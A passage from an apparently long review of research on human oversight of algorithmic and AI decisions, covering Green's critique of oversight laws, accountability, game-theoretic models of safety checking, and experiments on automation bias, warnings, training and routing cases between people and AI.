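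In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight gives agencies "a false sense of security" about adopting bad systems. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

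The first claim is about the sizes of *d* and *f*, which experiments have to determine. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the results mixed and try to identify the conditions under which oversight works. The algebra also gives some reason for caution about Green's conclusion, because an unreliable reviewer can still improve a weak system.

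Green's second claim still holds despite this objection. The inequality compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, but an agency can also choose not to use the software. Suppose caseworkers are 85% accurate alone and a new system is 70% accurate. With the clerk's rates of *d* and *f*, review raises the system's accuracy to 79.9%. The agency can truthfully report that human oversight improves the system, even though its decisions are less accurate than when caseworkers made them alone.

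Green also finds a contradiction in how courts describe the reviewer's job. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it anyway. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never do so.

Green proposes that government agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable in principle, then how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs little discretion could go mainly to a trustworthy algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows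 that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test this on lay people and then on practitioners, publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. It would then have to keep monitoring the results.

This would be a large improvement because it would replace an assumption about *d* and *f* with a measurement. It would also take time and money, and people would keep suffering from the old procedure's errors during the delay. Results from an experiment with lay people may not apply well to a caseworker with a backlog. Green's proposal therefore makes most sense for high-stakes decisions, and Green limits it to uses above some threshold of importance.

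### Who gets the blame

Human oversight can shield an organisation from blame even when it fails to protect the public. Green cites Elish (2019) to show that operators have long taken the blame when technical systems break down, even though more powerful people made the decisions that led to the harm. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the vendors had chosen to deploy a system they knew was inaccurate.

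This argument is persuasive when the overseer had no realistic chance to prevent the harm. It is weaker when the evidence of an error was easy to see, and Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly. A fair rule would base the overseer's responsibility on what they could see, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree. It could also hold the managers who set those conditions responsible.

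Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use computability theory to classify these arrangements by whether the person only monitors trivially, acts once at the end, or interacts with the system repeatedly. Safety and legal status vary greatly among them, and Chiodo and colleagues want the law to assign responsibility accordingly, so that people aren't made scapegoats. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* also objects to treating oversight as one generic thing. It distinguishes the person who makes the final decision from the operator of a system and from a worker who is one input in a supply chain. The inequality best fits the person who makes the final decision, since an operator such as a driver supervising a car has no list of outputs to accept or reject.

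### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's criticism but would keep human overseers and design institutions on the assumption that they will fail. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections and courts exist partly because citizens distrust people in power, and citizens can trust a government more because it has these checks.

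Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who examine it afterwards and can correct it. A bank clerk is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who reads the clerk's logs is a second-degree one. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency.

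At the bank, this could mean that clerks give reasons for accepting outputs as well as rejecting them, that their appointment as overseers expires unless tests show they still catch errors, and that two people decide the largest loans. An auditor could re-examine a sample of files to estimate *d* and *f*, which clerks can't do while doing the job.

The auditor is human too, and a second check adds little if the auditor sees the same file and agrees with the clerk for the same reasons, as can happen with the two reviewers of a biometric match. More layers can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. But even if the overseers are poor, Laux's approach has an advantage over a simple review requirement because someone has a duty to find out how well they perform. Only a check on the overseers can show whether the public's greater trust in systems with human involvement is justified.

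### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A lawmaker might want a human to make decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a machine that decides something important about a person treats them as a mere collection of data, so a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, the human matters because they listen, consider unusual circumstances and let the person contest the decision.

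The strong version is hard to accept as a basis for policy because a silent clerk who copies every output might satisfy it. Under the weaker version, a refused applicant must be able to speak to someone with the power to change the result. This favours a right to a hearing over routine review of every file, because the applicant never sees that review.

The argument from justification is similar. A defendant facing prison or a worker facing dismissal needs reasons to accept the decision or fight it, and some algorithms cannot give reasons a person would understand. But a clerk who doesn't know how the algorithm produced its score can only invent reasons afterwards. That might make the decision look more legitimate without giving the person affected a true explanation to contest.

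Resilience is a stronger argument. A hospital whose doctors can still read scans will cope better when its software fails, even if the doctors add nothing on an ordinary day. The hospital could preserve that ability by having doctors practice regularly without the software instead of signing every scan.

These reasons can outweigh some loss of accuracy. In 10,000 decisions, the 95% accurate system would make 500 errors, and the clerk's review would raise that to 585. A legislature may reasonably accept 85 more wrong decisions to protect dignity. It should then design the review for that purpose and not tell the public that the review makes decisions more accurate.

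### Trust that depends on enforcement

The review inequality takes the system's accuracy as given, but how much developers spend on safety depends partly on whether users and regulators check them. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this with evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy the strategies that earn others the most. They define trust as checking a developer less often, which is a behaviour and therefore closer to reliance than to trust in Lee and See's sense.

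In the model, users and developers interact for ten rounds. In each round, a user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 whenever the user adopts, loses 0.5 by making the system safe, and faces a penalty if an adopted system is unsafe. Users can always adopt or never adopt. They can also check every round and stop adopting if the system was unsafe. Two other strategies are to check less after three safe rounds in a row and to check less after three unsafe rounds. Each check lowers the user's payoff.

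If the penalty is only 0.1 and nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5, so unsafe development is more profitable. Against a user who checks and leaves after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round. With these payoffs, safety becomes more profitable once about 11% of users check, provided the rest always adopt. But each user would rather leave the checking to others.

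Bashir and colleagues found three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that people adopt because they still gain something, and safe systems that people adopt widely. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. In simulations with the penalty set at 0.1, the outcome also depended on the cost of checking. Developers built safe systems when checks cost very little. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the population cycled between safe and unsafe development as users relaxed and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, safety and adoption collapsed.

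These results support fines large enough to outweigh the savings from unsafe development, and disclosure that makes systems easy to check, such as published audits. A notice or certificate that only persuades users to stop checking could make systems less safe. However, checking is easier in the model than in practice. Every check reveals the truth, and each developer is always safe or always unsafe, so none can behave well for three rounds and then cut corners once users relax. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences between users, and they include regulators only as a fixed penalty.

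In an earlier model by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, regulators too can choose whether to enforce the rules. They receive funding when users adopt AI, and enforcement costs them money. In the basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing, however large the fine for unsafe developers. Rewarding regulators for catching violations helps, but it can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody to catch, and unsafe systems return.

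In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, outcomes were better when users adopted AI only if the regulator had a good reputation, since a lax regulator then lost its funding. The population could reach full adoption, safe development and steady enforcement when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 and adoption brought it 4, but not when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator could earn.

Public regulators seldom receive their budgets in this way, so the model better fits private auditors such as notified bodies, which manufacturers pay. The model also applies only if users can tell a strict regulator from a lax one and can refuse to use the system. Loan applicants, for example, can rarely do either.

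## Experiments on giving a person the final decision

Experimenters can come close to testing a human review requirement by letting some participants, but not others, change a system's output. They can also measure how often people reverse wrong outputs and how often they reverse right ones, which are the two rates in the review inequality.

### More use, slightly worse predictions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran a test of this kind in Switzerland. They paid 292 people, 54% of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with facts such as the student's favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that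 both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so almost the only difference between the sources was their labels.

The estimate became the final prediction for 108 randomly chosen participants, while the other 184 could change it first. The first group chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to change the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points and raised participants' confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, but the average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

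That loss is only about 3%, and rubber-stamping didn't cause it, since participants changed 63% of the estimates. The problem was that they didn't focus on the estimates with the largest errors (26 percentiles or more), adjusting 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they also moved it less than the others.

The test was hard for the reviewers because they were given the same facts as the model. An estimate was far off mainly when a student had done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. A bank clerk who can phone an applicant's employer has more information, so the result applies best to reviewers who have only the software's inputs. The rise in uptake applies only to the choice between an algorithm's advice and another person's, because participants could not choose to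 work without advice.

In a 2021 online experiment, announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, Naomi Aoki found that assuring people that humans are "still in the decision loop" matters for public trust in AI. Sele and Chugunova's participants also favored human oversight. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75.

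Requiring human review can make a system more popular with its users and the public without improving its decisions, so a government can't use their approval as evidence that the reviewers are catching mistakes.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers did much better in a 2023 experiment summarised in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Forty clinicians checked knee MRI scans for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. Each read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without.

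The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which was also higher than the roughly 91% that the AI achieved alone. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time, and they misdiagnosed fewer than 1% of the scans it had diagnosed correctly. They corrected roughly ten of its errors for every one they introduced, which easily satisfies the review inequality.

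Yet most reports of the experiment stress that the researchers attributed 45.5% of the clinicians' mistakes with the AI's help to automation bias. In these 132 of 290 mistakes, the clinicians had been right when reading alone and then agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis. In 833 other readings, they corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help. The 45.5% is therefore a share of the small number of mistakes that remained, and it would have been higher if the AI had eliminated more of the other 158.

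Some of the 132 may not be automation bias. In nearly two-fifths of the readings where both the AI and the unaided clinician were wrong, the clinician got the scan right in the assisted round, even though the AI's diagnosis was still wrong. Clinicians evidently change their minds about difficult scans from one reading to the next, and some of those changes will happen to match a wrong AI output.

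The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them, so their accounts were little help in finding the bias.

Radiologists rated mammograms far less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

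Those falls overstate the harm of bad advice because they are measured against reading with good advice, not unaided reading. Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the knee study. One likely reason is that the AI's errors in the knee study were mostly ones a clinician could see, since the clinicians reading alone were right on about 77% of the scans it got wrong. They also saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis. Experience helped in both studies but did not fully protect anyone from bad advice.

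Flawed recommendations from language models can also mislead doctors. In a trial of 44 physicians with AI training, those who received some flawed recommendations from a language model scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free ones (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

### Rejecting good advice

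Reviewers can also make a system worse by overruling it too often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was correct in 75% of trials. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of all trials, and it was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. This means they rejected 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. To improve on a system with 75% accuracy, they would have had to be more than three times as likely to reject incorrect advice as correct advice. They responded appropriately in 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

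Changing how the AI presented its advice didn't fix this. Between two of the versions tested, the share of correct outputs that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong outputs they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI, which is roughly what the algebra predicts. The knee study is an exception. Clinicians without sports medicine training scored 79.0% alone, well below the AI, and 95.5% with it.

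Newer research is also mixed. A 2026 review of the medical research by Jackson, Brown and colleagues, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons. The systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis are much weaker than today's. If the same pattern holds, giving people the final decision should help less often as AI gets better than people at more tasks.

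### Learning to disregard bad advice

People seem to learn how far to rely on a system only if someone tells them the right answers. Time alone, which a defender of review requirements might say people need, may therefore not be enough.

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task and advice from an algorithm whose quality the participants couldn't verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognise that it was biased but made their decisions worse. Revealing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions.

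The explanation result should worry legislators, because they can easily require an explanation and count it as a safeguard. Someone who learns that an algorithm is biased still has to work out which outputs are wrong, in which direction and by how much. A clerk who hears that credit scores are too low for recent immigrants might raise all of those immigrants' scores by the same amount, including the scores that were right.

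Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found something similar with chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on the AI.

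When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude only that the AI's record made no reliable difference without feedback, not that people preferred the unhelpful AI. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

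The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who know a subject well would presumably notice more of the errors themselves. But overseers often face questions they can't easily answer, which is one reason their employers buy the software.

In many jobs, reviewers learn whether a decision was right only years later, if at all. An employer could still give them some feedback by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, such as loans that have since been repaid or defaulted on. A legislature could require this, and it would probably do more good than requiring another explanation. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, went further by calling for randomised trials, as part of conformity assessment, to test whether people can oversee each high-risk system successfully.

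### Short sessions and small stakes

The stakes in these experiments were low. Sele and Chugunova's participants earned an average bonus of about six Swiss francs. The clinicians in the knee study read real scans, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A single session also can't show whether radiologists who use the same system for two years more often learn where it fails or stop checking its output.

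Higher stakes may not make people much better at reviewing AI suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that paying people for performance had no consistent effect on how well they did this. Their attitudes mattered more, with participants who were sceptical of AI catching errors more reliably and being more accurate overall. Suspicion alone can lower accuracy, so either these sceptics were also better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, or the suggestions were wrong often enough for suspicion to improve accuracy.

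BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but giving them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. *Check the box!*, a study of how people preselect job candidates with AI, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output. A separate rating for each skill gives a recruiter something specific to compare with the CV.

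A reminder on a screen is a weak substitute for legal responsibility. A doctor who could lose a licence might check more carefully, or might follow the software every time because agreeing with it is easier to defend in court. These experiments provide little evidence on which would happen.

### Judging before seeing the output

Most review requirements allow the reviewer to see the software's output before making a judgement. A law could instead require the reviewer to record a judgement first.

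Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which participants judged several defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Some participants saw the system's assessment before making their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, especially those who saw the assessment first.

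This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, since a log could record when the reviewer first answered and when the software displayed its own answer. An auditor could also use the data to count how often reviewers changed their minds and, where the correct answer is known, how often they were right to. The main drawback is that the rule would take up more of reviewers' time. In the knee study, the AI's help cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan, and a clinician who had to diagnose every scan first would lose much of that saving.

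People who judge first can still be swayed by bad advice. Jones and colleagues' participants all answered the questions before they talked to the AI, but many still gave up correct answers. A chatbot that argues for five minutes is probably harder to resist than a number on a screen.

Another option is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified a range of AI outputs, covering 16 of the 200 scans, in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that withholding its diagnosis on those scans would have reduced cases of automation bias by 41.7% and helpful corrections by only 3.2%, and lowered total mistakes from 290 to 265. They calculated this by substituting the clinicians' unaided answers for those scans, without running a new experiment, and they had chosen the range using the same data, so the real benefit would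 probably be smaller. In a simulation of this approach, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that it helped when the person was better than the AI at the task, but showing every prediction was preferable when the AI was better.

### Sending only some cases to people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) went further and let the AI decide some cases alone. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance to win $20. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. It estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

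The first stage, with 1,501 participants, measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence. Let *x* be the AI's stated probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false". Accuracy is highest if people decide whenever *V*(*x*) is larger than both *x* and 1 − *x*, and the AI decides otherwise.

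When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, it did no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was more confident, people would have done better to copy it. The best rule was to send people the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true and automate the rest. A second stage with 2,000 new participants compared this rule with four others.

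| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified prediction at one of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

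In this task, a ban on AI would have lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points compared with letting people see its predictions. Requiring people to make every decision would have lowered it by another 2.6 points compared with the best rule. The best rule was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did contribute, but nearly all of their contribution came from judging the uncertain cases without the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction in those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The best rule also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

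People in this experiment lost accuracy mainly by following the AI too little. When participants saw the AI's predictions and made every decision, at least 7.7% of their mistakes came from errors in combining the evidence, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who trace most of this to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's prediction roughly the right weight but gave their own information too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1.

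This suggests that reviewers don't simply defer to machines. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was a guess, but they still didn't follow the AI enough. Other groups make different mistakes. The knee clinicians almost never overruled a right diagnosis, while an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions but were not overconfident in their own. A law that warns every overseer about over-reliance, as the AI Act does, will therefore reach many people who rely on AI too little.

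Agarwal and colleagues also calculated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its stated probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best rule would send people 14% of the statements, compared with about 46% for GPT-4o, and would be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

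Fact-checking suits this approach unusually well because people have already labelled thousands of statements as true or false. Without those labels, nobody can tell whether an AI's "90% likely" is right nine times in ten, or at what level of confidence people start to do better than the AI. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It could collect some of this data by lending to a small random sample of low-scoring applicants and recording who repays, although it would lose money on those who don't.

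## Experiments on warning and training overseers

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act is based on the assumption that overseers who know about automation bias will show less of it. Researchers can test this by warning or training some participants, giving everyone a few incorrect outputs and comparing how the groups respond. They also need to count the correct outputs each group rejects, in case the warning only makes people more suspicious.

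### A warning about AI errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue for an imaginary disease. The tissue was made up of dark and light cells. Some participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and the others learned the reverse. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few who could not apply the rule.

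Participants then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation above each one, followed by 25 without the AI. The AI classified 50 of the first 60 correctly. The ten it got wrong all had the same mix of cells (40% dark in the first experiment, 60% dark in the other two). Participants could see the correct answer in all 60 samples, so those who followed a wrong recommendation overlooked evidence on the screen.

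In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. The second and third experiments used adults recruited online and tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The unwarned groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

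The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its subgroups.

| Experiment and group | Participants | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
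| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made less than half as many of these errors as those who received no figure. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted samples, by which time the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but students told the error rate did not differ significantly from those told the accuracy. They cite experiments by Kim and Song, who found that either wording lowered trust and acceptance, with no difference between the two. The evidence for giving users a figure is therefore better than the evidence for any particular wording.

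The same general warning worked well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the assisted part of the third. Averaged over both experiments, warned participants followed the wrong advice about 24% of the time, compared with 32% for unwarned participants. The gap was wider once the AI was off, at 14% compared with 26%. The AI's mistakes had carried over into people's own judgement, and the warning seems to have reduced this effect more than it reduced their mistakes while the AI was advising them.

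Vicente and Matute also base the claim about carry-over on the third experiment. In it, the warned group's later errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this evidence. The two experiments together are better evidence than the third alone.

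In the third experiment, participants who used the AI misclassified about 6% of the 60 samples even with the warning, compared with 3% for those working alone. The AI's correct advice helped with one difficult type of sample, but its wrong advice caused more errors than that help prevented. A hospital with a system like this should stop using it rather than rely on an on-screen warning.

The warning did not noticeably increase under-reliance. In the second experiment, both groups rejected between 1% and 2% of the correct recommendations. But these recommendations were easy to recognize as correct, and a loan officer with an ambiguous file could much more easily doubt a correct one. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

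Participants' beliefs about the AI poorly predicted their behavior. Students who received no figure estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true rate of 17% than the estimates of the "20% wrong" group (27%) or the "80% correct" group (35%), yet they followed wrong advice more than either group did. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned users of the AI reported almost the same trust in healthcare AI, 6.2 and 6.3 out of 9.

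### More checking, but no better choices

Warnings can also make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to use an AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise.

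One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. Another read that Article 22 of the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with eight in the control group. They chose an average of 4.4 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the control group chose 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. Neither difference in these choices was significant, yet the warned group rated the quality of their own decisions at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 in the control group.

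In the second task, the warned group checked significantly more only in the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not reveal the dashboard's errors. The task was also fairly easy, so there was little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues found that checking was most strongly linked to better choices when people checked the pages that revealed the errors. A warning should therefore tell people where to look, for example by advising recruiters to compare each applicant's qualifications with the essential requirements.

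The reminder of legal responsibility did not significantly affect checking or the choices. Replacing the dashboard's overall score with three separate ratings did not significantly improve the choices either.

An employer could easily misread results like these, because it would see in its logs that staff opened more pages after the warning, and staff would say in a survey that their decisions had improved.

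### Physicians with AI training

Article 4 of the AI Act asks organisations to support AI literacy, presumably because a course can teach much more than a warning can. But in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations misled physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

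Participants diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication. The group whose recommendations contained errors gave the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases came with flawed recommendations, so if performance on the others was unaffected, scores on those three were about 28 points lower.

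All 44 physicians had taken the training, so this does not prove that it was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors, also recruited only people with AI training. Such trials can show how trained doctors perform with a language model, but not how much the training contributed.

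*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared untrained people with people trained by playing the role of a language model. The trained group scored higher on a scale of AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain in understanding data. The groups gave almost identical answers to the two questions about persuasion by AI, one on recognising it and one on its influence. The literacy score does not show whether employees accept fewer wrong outputs or reject more right ones, though a company could still report a higher score as a success.

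To find that out, an employer could put half its clerks through a course and make the rest wait three months. Before the second group started, every clerk would review the same 100 old files, including some with wrong scores. The employer would then compare the two groups' error rates. This would cost little more than the course, since the clerks waiting for training serve as the control group.

### A signal for each case

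In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a signal about each recommendation would help physicians who already had AI training. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians were assigned to see two cues whenever they opened a recommendation.

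The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second was a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

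Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could range from slight to large.

This trial tests much more than awareness, because the red light shows doctors which recommendations to doubt, while a general warning would only alert them that some are wrong. The light is in effect a second opinion from other AI systems, and it could help a doctor who had never heard of automation bias. The trial also cannot show how much the accuracy figure contributed, because the same physicians saw both cues. Measuring that would have required a third group that saw only the figure.

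The overall score also does not show whether the cues caused under-reliance, because physicians might have gained many points on the cases with planted errors and lost a few on the others. Separate results for the two kinds of case would show this.

The light would probably be less useful in a real hospital, where fewer recommendations are wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. About 89% of red lights would mark an error if half of all recommendations were wrong, as in the trial, but only about 30% would if 5% were wrong. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the light, as operators do with other alarms that are often false. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked it.

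Giving people more information about each case does not always help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised the share of trials with appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more often. The coloured light is more likely to help people make this distinction because it draws on an assessment by other models.

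### Teaching people about the bias itself

Vicente and Matute, like Kupfer and colleagues, warned people about the system's errors, whereas Article 14(4)(b) concerns the overseer's own tendency to over-rely on the system. Aviation researchers tested training about that tendency decades ago. They distinguish commission errors, in which a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the automation, from omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because the automation gave no alert.

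Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. According to Kupfer and colleagues' description of the experiment, trained participants also did better than those who were only prompted to verify the system. This is probably the closest test of the premise behind Article 14(4)(b), and it partly supports that premise. The remaining omission errors matter for systems that raise alerts. A bank clerk trained on automation bias may question a suspicious fraud alert but never look at the transactions the software did not flag.

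Adding a second person did not help. Two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making professional pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Many pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so an overseer's sincere statement that they checked everything is weak evidence that they did.

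### Practising with failures

Trainers can also let people experience a failure instead of describing one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

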